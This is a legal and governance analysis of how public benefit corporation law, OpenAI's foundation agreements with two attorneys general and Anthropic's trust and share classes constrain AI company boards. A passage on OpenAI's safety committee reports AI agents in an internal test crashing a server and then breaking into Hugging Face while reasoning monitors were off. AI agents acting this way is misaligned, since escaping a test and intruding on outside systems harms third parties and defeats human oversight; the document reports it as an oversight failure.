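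| B Corp certificate | Depends on the legal form | Depends on the legal form | B Lab, by withdrawing the certificate |

A PBC differs most from an ordinary corporation when directors openly say they put something above profit. The founders of Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, controlled the company and adopted a takeover defence to preserve its culture of community service. eBay, a minority stockholder, sued, and in 2010 a Delaware judge struck the defence down. The judge reasoned that the founders, having chosen a for-profit form, could not defend a policy that openly rejected maximising the company's value for stockholders. If Craigslist had been a PBC with community service in its certificate, the founders would have had a much stronger case.

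### What would have changed at Twitter

Elon Musk offered about $44 billion for Twitter in April 2022. Stavros Gadinis thinks the directors had a duty to accept, and told ABC News that this was "the situation that the public benefit charter is trying to avoid".

Gadinis may slightly overstate how little choice Twitter's directors had. Delaware courts have let ordinary boards refuse a bid that they reasonably consider too low, or that would disrupt a serious long-term plan. But Twitter's directors would have needed a reason connected to the company's value, and a fear that Musk would be bad for public debate was not enough.

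Suppose Twitter had also received a $40 billion offer from a buyer who promised to keep its rules against abuse. Under *Revlon*, an ordinary board selling for cash would have had to favour Musk's $44 billion offer. A PBC's balancing duty still applies during a sale, so if Twitter had been a PBC with healthy public debate as its stated benefit, the board could have accepted the lower offer and told stockholders that this benefit justified their receiving $4 billion less.

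The board could also have sold to Musk. Directors who weighed the public benefit and decided that $4 billion mattered more would almost certainly have satisfied section 365. If they had refused him, the stockholders could have elected new directors who would accept. The public benefit corporation form gives the board more room to refuse, but it does not change who chooses the board. Anthropic uses a separate trust to change how its directors are chosen.

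### The six-month delay before a PBC board

Suppose the board weighing a six-month delay runs a Delaware PBC whose stated benefit is the safe development of AI. It must consider the risk to people outside the company, the $10 billion that waiting would cost investors, and its stated benefit. It may then do either. (OpenAI's directors have less freedom, because a special rule tells them to consider only the mission in safety and security decisions.)

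If the board delays, it can be more candid than the board of an ordinary corporation, because it doesn't have to argue that caution will eventually make stockholders money. It can record in its minutes that the delay will never benefit stockholders and that the directors chose it to protect other people. An investor who sued would have to show that the board had ignored investors' financial interests altogether or that no sensible person would have given up $10 billion for that much safety, and either would be hard to prove if the risk was serious.

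If the board releases the model, the people at risk cannot challenge the balance it struck. A stockholder with a large enough stake could, but would have to know about the decision. The stockholder's strongest argument would be that the directors never considered the danger, but these directors believe the risk estimate and have discussed it, so the claim would probably fail. A court would also have to stop the release before the company published the model's weights, because it could not recover every copy afterwards.

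The stockholders who can sue would also bear the $10 billion loss, but some may care more about safety than money. A pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies might lose more from an AI disaster than it gained from one company's early release. In 2024 a Delaware court dismissed a claim that Meta's directors had to protect investors' other holdings. A PBC's directors must consider other businesses that their conduct materially affects, so a fund would have a better argument against a PBC, although the board could still decide against the fund.

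### How the form has worked so far

Investors will put money into PBCs. Delaware had thousands of them by July 2020, and WSGR cited B Lab figures showing that benefit corporations of all kinds had raised at least $2.75 billion. Most startups still chose the ordinary corporate form.

A few PBCs have also been publicly traded. Laureate Education, which runs universities, listed as one in 2017, followed by the insurer Lemonade in 2020 and the eyewear company Warby Parker in 2021. Veeva Systems, which makes software for drug companies, went public as an ordinary corporation in 2013 and converted to a PBC in 2021. WSGR knew of no listed Delaware company that had converted before the 2020 amendments, so the lower voting threshold may have helped. But Veeva's stockholders approved the change by a margin that would also have met the old threshold.

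These companies are weak evidence of how the form would work for AI developers. ABC News notes that they are all much smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI, and their public benefits mostly fit well with their business. Lemonade gives some leftover premiums to charities that its customers choose, which is also good marketing. Warby Parker donates glasses as it sells them. Veeva's benefit includes making its customers' industries more productive, which a software company would want to do anyway. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that "the real test emerges if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

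In a 2015 article, the law professor J. Haskell Murray found that fewer than one in ten benefit corporations in states other than Delaware had published the reports the law required of them. Many were very small businesses that may not have known about the duty, so the figure is weak evidence of how a company with a large legal department would behave. A similar study of Delaware PBCs would be difficult, because they can comply fully by sending a document only to their stockholders.

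No court appears to have held the directors of a Delaware PBC liable for failing to meet the balancing requirement, so a board deciding on a risky release today has no precedent of liability to deter it. The form has existed only since 2013, and few PBCs have had listed shares, so until recently almost no one outside a company's own founders and investors could meet the ownership threshold for suing. It is therefore too early to infer that boards have behaved well, or that judges would never rule against them.

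People outside a PBC can still sue it under other laws. In 2021, customers of Vital Farms, an egg producer and listed PBC, sued it over its claims about how its hens lived. They relied on consumer-protection law, which applies equally to ordinary companies.

### How xAI gave up the status

xAI used Nevada's version of the form, which is stricter than Delaware's in several ways. Under the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations* chapter, a benefit corporation must report every year, assess itself against a standard developed by an independent body, and post the report on its website if it has one. Leaving takes two-thirds of the votes of every class of shares, including classes that normally have no vote. A director can sue to enforce the duties whatever their shareholding, and the company can give the same right to anyone it names in its founding document. Without such a provision,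 the intended beneficiaries have no right to sue in Nevada either.

Press accounts differ on how xAI began. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reports that xAI incorporated as a PBC in 2023. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a state record printed on 14 April that year, shows only for-profit articles and an initial list filed on 9 March. That fits the Future of Life Institute's account, in which xAI began as an ordinary company and amended its articles in April.

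The Decoder reported that xAI adopted the purpose of having a "material positive impact" on society and the environment. This wording is almost identical to Nevada's definition of general public benefit. Every benefit corporation in the state has that purpose by law, so adopting it committed xAI to nothing specific about AI. Nevada requires a company to use an outsider's standard for its annual assessment but lets it do the assessment itself, although The Decoder wrote that an outsider would have to do it.

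xAI's public benefit corporation status had ended by 9 May 2024, according to TipRanks. If the company's financial year followed the calendar, its first annual report was due by 29 April. Later in May, xAI announced that it had raised $6 billion. Given the timing, investors may have wanted a simpler structure, but Musk may have wanted the change himself. xAI gave no public explanation.

Hardly anyone noticed that xAI was no longer a benefit corporation. The complaint in *Musk v. Altman* on file in November 2024 still called X.AI Corp. "a Nevada benefit corporation", six months after that status had ended. OpenAI (2025) repeated the mistake in its counterclaims in April 2025. Fortune (2025) listed xAI beside Anthropic as a PBC in early May, and the *Second Amended Complaint, Musk v. Altman* (2025) used the old description again on 22 May. Musk's lawyers may have copied it from one draft to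 the next. OpenAI had good reason to embarrass Musk over the change, but it evidently had not checked. The change became widely known only when CNBC reported it in August 2025. By then xAI had merged with X, formerly Twitter, and the combined company had not restored the status.

A stricter voting requirement for leaving the form did not keep xAI a benefit corporation, because such a requirement matters only when some investors object. Anthropic could not leave as quietly because, as a listed company, it would have to tell its stockholders, and therefore the public, what it was asking them to approve.

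### Permission to put the public first, or a label

Some lawyers value the PBC mainly for what it permits directors to do. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo call the freedom it gives directors "an enormous advantage" for a company that wants to pursue public aims and still make a profit. WSGR notes that the form also requires directors to consider other people's interests, and may relieve the pressure to consider only short-term value when they sell the company. On this reading, the lack of lawsuits is not a great problem, because the form still protects directors who already want to be careful from investors who would object.

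On a sceptical reading, PBC status does little to constrain directors. Those who care only about profit can hold a meeting about the public benefit, record that they considered it, and then do what they had planned. They also choose the measures used in their own report. The people they harm have no claim under the statute, and a majority of stockholders can remove the public benefit if the board proposes its removal. Meanwhile, customers and employees may trust the company more because it is a PBC.

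Delaware's statute is better read as permitting directors to pursue a public benefit than as binding them to a promise to the public. That permission could have made a real difference at Craigslist and Twitter. But it does little if directors do not want to use it, or if investors can replace directors who do. The protection that PBC status offers the public therefore depends heavily on who appoints an AI company's board.

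A company can use its certificate to bind itself more tightly. The certificate can require a two-thirds vote to give up public benefit corporation status, yearly publication of the company's report, and an assessment of its work by an outside body. It can also provide that failing to meet the balancing duty counts as disloyalty, which would expose directors to damages. Delaware's section 367 would still prevent people without shares from enforcing that duty. A Nevada company could go further and give a safety organisation the right to sue it.

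## OpenAI's foundation and its agreements with two attorneys general

The OpenAI Foundation, the charitable nonprofit founded in 2015 and since renamed, has the sole power to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. It holds this power through a special class of shares called Class N common stock. The Foundation also owns ordinary shares, which made up 26% of the company when the recapitalisation closed on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft then held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

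The Foundation could sell every ordinary share in its 26% stake to pay for medical research and still choose the whole board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware required this control, along with about twenty other terms, as a condition of not opposing the recapitalisation.

### How the first plan failed

OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have ended nonprofit control. A new company would have run the business, and the nonprofit would have hired staff to fund work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) explains that the plan would also have removed nearly all of the attorneys general's oversight of the business, because they supervise charities and the charity would no longer have controlled the business.

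Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review that October after hearing of the idea. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with Rob Bonta's office in California. EyesOnOpenAI, which the Economic Security Project describes as a coalition of more than 60 Californian civic groups, wanted OpenAI to hand its charitable assets to an independent charity.

OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025. OpenAI (2025) told Bonta that the nonprofit's board had decided to keep control after "serious deliberation" and engagement with civic leaders and both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. The two accounts are compatible, but the board knew that either official could sue to block the original plan.

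The revised plan still did not ensure that directors would put the charitable mission first. Not For Private Gain warned that month that the directors of a Delaware PBC would have to do so only if the certificate of incorporation required it. After five more months of negotiation, directors had to put the mission first only in safety and security decisions. The nonprofit also lost its reserved right to govern any AGI that OpenAI built.

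### Who can enforce the agreements

The California Attorney General set out the state's terms in a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025. The next day, Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection with largely the same conditions. Neither document is a court order, so an attorney general would have to sue before a judge could punish OpenAI for ignoring a term.

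The only parties to the memorandum are Bonta, acting for the people of California, and the nonprofit. It can end only if both agree in writing, so OpenAI cannot drop it on its own the way Google dropped its weapons pledge. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, but the memorandum gives no right to sue to OpenAI's users, its employees or anyone its models might harm.

OpenAI Group PBC is not a party either, although many of the terms describe what it will do. If the company failed to publish a required report, Bonta's most direct claim would be against the Foundation, which would then have to use its power over the company's board. (The lawyer who signed for the nonprofit was deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating company.)

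The memorandum sets no fines, but Bonta could seek a court order enforcing a particular term. He could also reopen the whole deal if OpenAI had given him false information, because he made his approval conditional on the information being accurate and reserved all his rights. Undoing the recapitalisation after investors have relied on it would be drastic, so the narrower order is the more credible threat.

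Jennings's office describes the attorney general as the legal representative of a Delaware nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". Members of the public cannot sue over the fiduciary duty to humanity stated in the Charter, so enforcement depends on Jennings, who can sue over the nonprofit's duties. She is an elected official in a state of about a million people, and her successor may be less interested in enforcement.

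### Choosing and removing directors

The Foundation can remove the company's directors at any time, but other stockholders also have some power to do so. According to Not For Private Gain, the certificate lets stockholders remove up to a third of the board in any twelve-month period by a two-thirds vote.

Stockholders other than the Foundation would find it hard to win a vote to remove a director. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation keeps its 26%, the others hold 74% and need about 67% of all votes, or nine-tenths of their shares. They could not reach that without Microsoft. Removal would become easier if OpenAI issued new shares. If that reduced the Foundation's stake to 15%, the others would need less than four-fifths of their shares. The Foundation would still choose the replacement, so investors could remove a director for being too cautious but could not install their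 own candidate.

The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or create more Class N shares. These rights last only as long as the Foundation keeps its Class N shares, and the memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give them up. Bonta would get 21 days' notice before the Foundation consented to a change of control. He could hire experts at its expense and ask a court to stop the change, but he has no veto.

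### The mission-only rule

Under both agreements, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide "safety and security issues". On these issues, the rule replaces the usual balancing duty of a PBC's directors, which still applies to all other decisions, including those about prices, hiring and lobbying.

The attorneys general can enforce the rule through their agreements. The Foundation can enforce it by replacing directors or suing as a stockholder. Other stockholders might also be able to sue, but Delaware sets a minimum stake for claims about the balancing duty, and it is unclear whether that minimum would apply to them.

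The rule is in the article of the certificate that states the company's mission, so changing it requires the Foundation's approval. Removing it would also breach the memorandum unless Bonta agreed. The 21-day notice requirement covers changes to the mission but does not clearly cover changes to this rule, so Bonta might learn of an amendment only after it took effect.

Neither attorney general has published a full definition of "safety and security". In the memorandum, the term includes everything the Safety and Security Committee does, but this clarifies it only for readers who know what the committee does. The term must cover releasing a model that could help hackers. It might also cover a contract with the Pentagon, or a design that keeps teenagers talking to ChatGPT late into the night. If the directors treat that design as a product decision instead, they can weigh children's welfare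 against revenue.

Even where it applies, the rule restricts which interests directors may consider but not what they may decide. A director may not vote for an early release because it would enrich investors, but may vote for it because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. The director might sincerely believe this or might use it as cover for serving investors, and a court would have little besides the minutes to tell which. Not For Private Gain therefore calls on the attorneys general to require written records, made at the time, showing that the committee considered only the mission.

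A legal paper whose abstract appeared on LexBlog argues more broadly that Delaware designed the PBC for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose, whereas OpenAI used it to give a mission-driven organisation more room for profit. The rules that protect directors who give up profit for the public's sake can then also protect directors who favour profit over the mission. The mission-only rule was meant to prevent this in safety and security decisions, which could do the most harm. It remains a serious problem for other decisions, where a director who favours investors after some thought is almost certainly safe from liability.

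### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board. It can require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. It does not need a court's permission. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor quoted in LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, thought the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal, but said much would depend on who its members were.

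The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. The chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, attends the company's board meetings as an observer and receives the information its directors get. The other members may serve on both the foundation's and the company's boards, so directors who approve a release might later review it as members of the committee.

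A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security actions. The Foundation can enforce that contract. If the committee let dangerous models through for commercial reasons, the attorneys general could sue the Foundation's directors for breaching their duty to the mission. The Foundation can change the committee's powers, but must tell Bonta before making any material change.

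OpenAI has not published the contract or the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what needs its approval. The committee oversees "model development and deployment", which should include tests inside the company, but the memorandum's only explicit example of a power to stop something is the power to stop a release.

### The other terms

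The attorneys general can enforce each of the terms below. The Foundation can also enforce the term on free support, which is in a separate contract between it and the company. OpenAI cannot drop any of the terms from California's memorandum without the state attorney general's consent.

| Term | What OpenAI must do | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Give 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a headquarters outside California | Whether weakening the mission-only rule counts |
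| Meetings | Make company executives available every quarter, and a committee of the Foundation's board twice a year | How much detail they must give about risks |
| Separate director | Within a year, have one director besides Kolter who serves only on the Foundation's board | What expertise the director needs |
| Independence | Have a majority of independent directors on the company's board | Which outside interests disqualify a director; the company's board decides |
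| Public report | Report at least yearly on progress toward the mission | How to measure progress |
| Charter | Publish the Charter, whose principles the company will use to pursue the mission | When the company must stop competing and assist a rival |
| Free support | Give the Foundation the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs | What is reasonable; the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree |

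The reporting duty goes well beyond Delaware's PBC law, which requires only a statement to stockholders every two years. The Charter term gives OpenAI's promise to assist a rival AGI project some legal support for the first time. That support is weak because the promise is not in the company's certificate and OpenAI still judges whether a rival qualifies. But an attorney general could object if OpenAI deleted the Charter or announced that it would ignore it.

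### Two directors out of eleven

OpenAI met the deadline for a separate director about seven weeks early, when the OpenAI Foundation announced on 9 September 2026 that Paul Christiano had joined its board. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment satisfied the memorandum but calls it the bare minimum, and suspects it was a public-relations move after the Hugging Face attack. Still, Christiano has the kind of expertise that Not For Private Gain had asked for ten months earlier.

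The appointment did not reduce the overlap between the boards. OpenAI had said that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only there, which suggested that someone would leave the company's board, but it brought in a newcomer instead. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors now also sit on the company's board. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, would need the support of four of those nine to win a vote.

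OpenAI says the overlap between the boards avoids "fragmented governance" and helps the mission and the business advance together. Directors who know the business should be harder to mislead, and two boards in conflict could paralyse the company. But the Foundation's main power is to replace the company's directors, so the nine directors who sit on both boards would be deciding whether to replace themselves. The agreements deal with this mostly through yearly training on the duties of each role.

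Several directors also have business interests that could affect their judgement. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that EyesOnOpenAI had asked Bonta to investigate the contract. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, the two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are OpenAI customers.

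These facts make the independence requirement look weak, because the company's board decides which relationships count, but they don't prove that OpenAI accepted bad terms to benefit its directors. On a strict reading, Altman is the only director who clearly fails the test, since he is the only one who works for the company.

### What the safety committee did

In October 2025 Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence came in May 2026, when Kolter testified at Musk's trial that the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay" of models twice, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said that nobody had pushed back. The public does not know which models were delayed, for how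 long or at what cost, so the testimony shows that the committee uses its power but not that it would do so with billions of dollars at stake.

The Hugging Face attack reflects much worse on OpenAI. Not For Private Gain traced the decisions that preceded it in a September 2026 assessment. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to a test of its AI agents but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later, and the agents then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was not running its monitors of the models' reasoning on those tests.

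Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule. But the rule binds directors, and employees made the known decisions. If nobody told the board or the committee about the warning signs, the directors may have complied with the rule because they had nothing to decide. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack, but has not said whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes.

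A few part-time directors can hardly follow every test at a company of this size. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee had its own staff, and in September the Foundation still had no chief executive. Taylor testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The agreements do not force the Foundation to work this way. If the committee lacks staff, the Foundation's board can demand them from the company free of charge, and it has the final say on how many it reasonably needs.

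The attorneys general have defended the deal by promising to watch it. Bonta said his office would be "keeping a close eye on OpenAI", and Jennings said hers was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Bonta did sue over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026, but his claims were for unfair competition and public nuisance, which he could have brought without the memorandum. The agreements may have helped by giving his office regular meetings with executives, though nobody outside those meetings knows what OpenAI disclosed.

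### A very rich charity that has spent little

The Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with about $167 billion, more than any other US charity. The figures come from a tax filing that the New York Times obtained, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The year-end total includes $140.2 billion of equity in the company and rights to a further $26.8 billion of shares. The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025.

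The Foundation's $41 million in grants was about three times the $14 million it had in January, but only about one four-thousandth of its year-end assets. The second comparison is unfair because the Foundation received its shares only at the end of October. The company was also unlisted, so the Foundation would have had to sell shares or borrow against them before it could spend much.

The later spending plans are a better test. The Foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to AI resilience, meaning technical work on reducing AI's risks, but has set no deadline. In March 2026 it made its first full-time hires and said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. At $1 billion a year, it would take 25 years to spend the $25 billion. Not For Private Gain points out that $1 billion is less than 1% of the Foundation's roughly $200 billion, while US law requires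 private foundations to pay out about 5% a year, which would be $10 billion. That rule does not apply to the Foundation, which is not legally a private foundation, and a new organisation might waste money if it gave away $10 billion in its first year. Still, Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, and a charity that believes this has an unusually strong reason to spend quickly.

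The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation's 26% stake was initially worth about $130 billion, which valued the company at $500 billion, so the warrant would begin to pay out at a valuation of around $5 trillion if OpenAI issued no new shares. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution. The effect on any one release is probably small, because a six-month delay in 2026 should matter little to the share price in 2040. But the warrant gives the charity that oversees the company's safety another financial interest in the company's growth.

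### What a stock-market listing would change

OpenAI filed confidentially for a public listing in June 2026, and Not For Private Gain cites reports that it plans to list in 2027 or sooner. Within days of the filing, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general was investigating the company over user safety, data practices and child protection, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026).

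A stock market listing would dilute the Foundation's 26% stake, but the Foundation would keep control of OpenAI as long as its Class N shares still let it appoint the board. The risk is that underwriters or large investors might ask for changes before the listing, and the same nine people would consider the request for both the company and the Foundation. California Attorney General Rob Bonta would get notice if the changes weakened the Class N rights. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm publicly that these rights and the safety committee's contract will remain in force after the listing.

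If OpenAI sold shares to the public, it would have to disclose large dealings with its own executives and directors and file its most important contracts. Its prospectus would have to describe how the Foundation controls the company, and investors could sue if the description were misleading. Outsiders may learn more about the safety committee's powers from these disclosures than they have from the first year of the agreements.

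### The six-month delay at OpenAI

Delaying a model's release to lower a risk to people outside the company is a clear example of a safety matter under the mission-only rule, so OpenAI Group's directors may not count the investors' $10 billion loss as a reason to release it. That includes the Foundation's part of the loss, which would be about $2.6 billion if the loss fell equally on every share. Like the directors of a nonprofit, they may release the model early only if they believe that would serve the mission better than waiting.

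If they released the model anyway, the safety committee could stop them. Kolter would probably know about the decision, because he attends the company's board meetings, but he would need the support of committee members who may have just voted for the release. Bonta or Jennings could also go to court without owning shares, but they would have to find out in time, and the next quarterly meeting might be too late.

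Investors would have little legal recourse if the board waited, because the certificate forbids the directors to consider investors' losses. With the votes of nearly all the shares that the Foundation does not own, investors could remove three of the company's nine directors within a year, but the Foundation would name the successors.

Executives can avoid the rule most easily before the question reaches the board. In this case the directors have seen the risk estimate. If executives had left out the estimate and presented the delay as a choice between two launch dates, the directors would have weighed the $10 billion as an ordinary business matter, and neither the committee nor the attorneys general would have had an obvious reason to intervene.

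## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and share classes

Anthropic's directors have the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation in all their decisions, including those about safety, with no equivalent of OpenAI's mission-only rule. Anthropic instead changed who chooses the directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no Anthropic stock, elects four of the seven. The company's seven co-founders control the election of the other three through a single share, which Anthropic created for its stock-market listing in November 2026.

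### A trust without beneficiaries

In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for particular people, the beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust has a purpose instead of beneficiaries. Charitable trusts work this way, but the purpose does not have to be charitable. In 2022, for example, the family that owned the clothing company Patagonia gave all its voting stock to a purpose trust, which must protect the company's environmental values.

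In a 2023 statement, Anthropic described its trust as a purpose trust under Delaware common law, with the same purpose as the company. The trust's main asset is Class T stock, a special class that carries the right to elect and remove directors.

A trust set up to serve a purpose needs someone with the legal right to hold its trustees to that purpose. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early sceptical analysis, quotes an account by John Morley, a Yale law professor who helped design the trust, and his co-authors. They wrote that the trust agreement lets the company enforce the trust, along with groups of stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. This is an odd arrangement for a body that exists to resist financial pressure, because investors have an obvious reason to sue trustees for being too cautious but much less reason to sue them for being too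 lax. The agreement, as Morley and his co-authors described it, gives the public no right to enforce the trust.

The trustees' powers are also narrow. Anthropic must notify them before it takes certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. They also contribute a closing commentary to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), a self-assessment of its progress that the company plans to publish every year. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic's stock-market filing explicitly states that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust can most likely stop company decisions only by electing directors who will stop them, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) described the trust as able to stop decisions.

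### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have chosen their own successors by majority vote. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), they must notify the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board before appointing anyone.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chair of its board, sits on that committee, though a listed company normally needs independent directors in that role. As KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explained, Anthropic is exempt because the trust elects most of its board, which makes it a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. The trust's power over the board therefore lets a top executive learn in advance who will join the trust, which gives her a chance to object but not a veto.

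Four of the five seats had trustees in October 2026:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity.
- Richard Fontaine heads a think tank on national security, the Center for a New American Security.
- Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.
- Christopher Stubbs, whose appointment Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, is a physicist who advises the government on national security.

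Turnover among the trustees has been high. Shah is the only one of the original five still serving. Paul Christiano, another original trustee, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In January, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, but he was no longer a trustee by October.

The trustees are independent of management and investors and hold no equity in the company, as Anthropic (2026) said when it announced Bernanke's appointment. Unlike a director who owns stock, a trustee loses no money if a delay costs investors $10 billion. This makes it easier for trustees to support an expensive precaution, but it does not help them recognise when one is necessary.

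The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, among other fields. None of the four current trustees became known for AI safety research, as Christiano did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That is a reasonable description, although the trustees' main job is to judge potential directors, which requires less technical knowledge than judging models. They are better able to stop directors from putting money first than to notice a danger that the company's researchers have missed.

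### A majority that the trust was slow to use

In 2021, Anthropic planned an earlier version of the trust, a committee that would elect its first director in 2023, but replaced it with the present trust before then. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how the new trust's share of a five-member board would rise from one director to two and then three. The dates depended partly on how much money Anthropic raised, but the trust would have a majority within four years. Anthropic wanted time to correct mistakes in an experimental design, and thought a young company worked best with few people to consult.

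Anthropic raised money quickly, and Longterm Wiki, an automatically compiled database, dates the end of this phase-in to November 2024. The trust took much longer to fill its seats. It elected Jay Kreps, a software executive, in May 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, a year later. It then elected Chris Liddell, a former White House official, in February 2026 and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April. By then the board had seven seats, and the trust was entitled to fill four of them.

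Kreps resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's certificate of incorporation. The trust had had the right to elect a majority of the board for almost two years, but the directors it elected had been a majority for only a month or two. Kreps's departure left the board evenly split, with three directors elected by the trust and three who were not. In a tie, the certificate then in force gave the deciding vote to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, unless he had a conflict of interest.

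The delays may be justified, since suitable candidates are scarce and many have ties to Anthropic's customers or competitors, but while a seat is empty the trust has no vote from that seat.

### Five classes of shares

The listing created a second centre of power. Until then, Anthropic's leaders had no extra voting power, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that in September 2026 the company asked its shareholders to approve a special class of stock for the founders. The new certificate has five classes of common stock.

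| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | General matters, including three directors. One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total while Class F exists |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| T | The trust (one share) | No | Electing and removing four directors |
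| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including three directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | A few specified matters |

Anthropic's Class N shares carry almost no votes and convert to Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. OpenAI also has Class N shares, but those let its Foundation appoint the whole board.

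The general vote covers most stockholder decisions, such as mergers and shareholder proposals, and elects three directors. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* identified two as Dario and Daniela Amodei, with the third still to be named. Before the listing, investors with preferred stock had elected one director by themselves. The founders' share now carries enough votes to elect all three directors, so the founders gained control of a seat that investors had filled.

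According to Zinner's account of the final prospectus, filling one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval, so the trust can be sure of filling only three by itself.

The seven founders vote their share as a group by majority, so four who agree can direct the entire 50.1%. If they cannot reach a majority, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the Class A shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Issuing more stock does not dilute the share.

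### What a large investor can do

An investor who bought 10% of Anthropic's Class A shares would have 4.99% of the general vote, because all Class A shares together carry 49.9%. The investor would have no vote on the trust's four directors. The shares would cost about $100 billion, since Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion and Class A makes up roughly two-thirds of its stock. Amazon, Google and a charitable fund hold the rest, about a third, as Class N.

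Investors could not outvote the founders by joining forces, because the founders could win with 50.1% of the vote even if every Class A share were voted against them. By Lichtenberg's figures, each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together, the founders' shares make up roughly 15% of the class, which would raise their total vote to about 57%.

The investor has more influence if the founders are deadlocked, because the founders' votes then split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. If Class A splits 60 to 40 in favour of a proposal, the proposal wins 60% of the total vote, and the investor's 10% of Class A counts for 10% of that total.

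The listing raised money without giving the buyers control. Besides the $81.3 billion public offering, Anthropic sold $26 billion of stock privately to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. All of it was Class N. After the two sales, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner, and neither could vote on general matters.

### Who can change or end the trust

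Accounts seem to conflict over who can overrule the trustees. Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor, has said that a supermajority of investors can. The analysis by loops found no such power in the certificate. Mowshowitz read the stock-market filing as letting the founders and employees, acting together, overrule the trustees.

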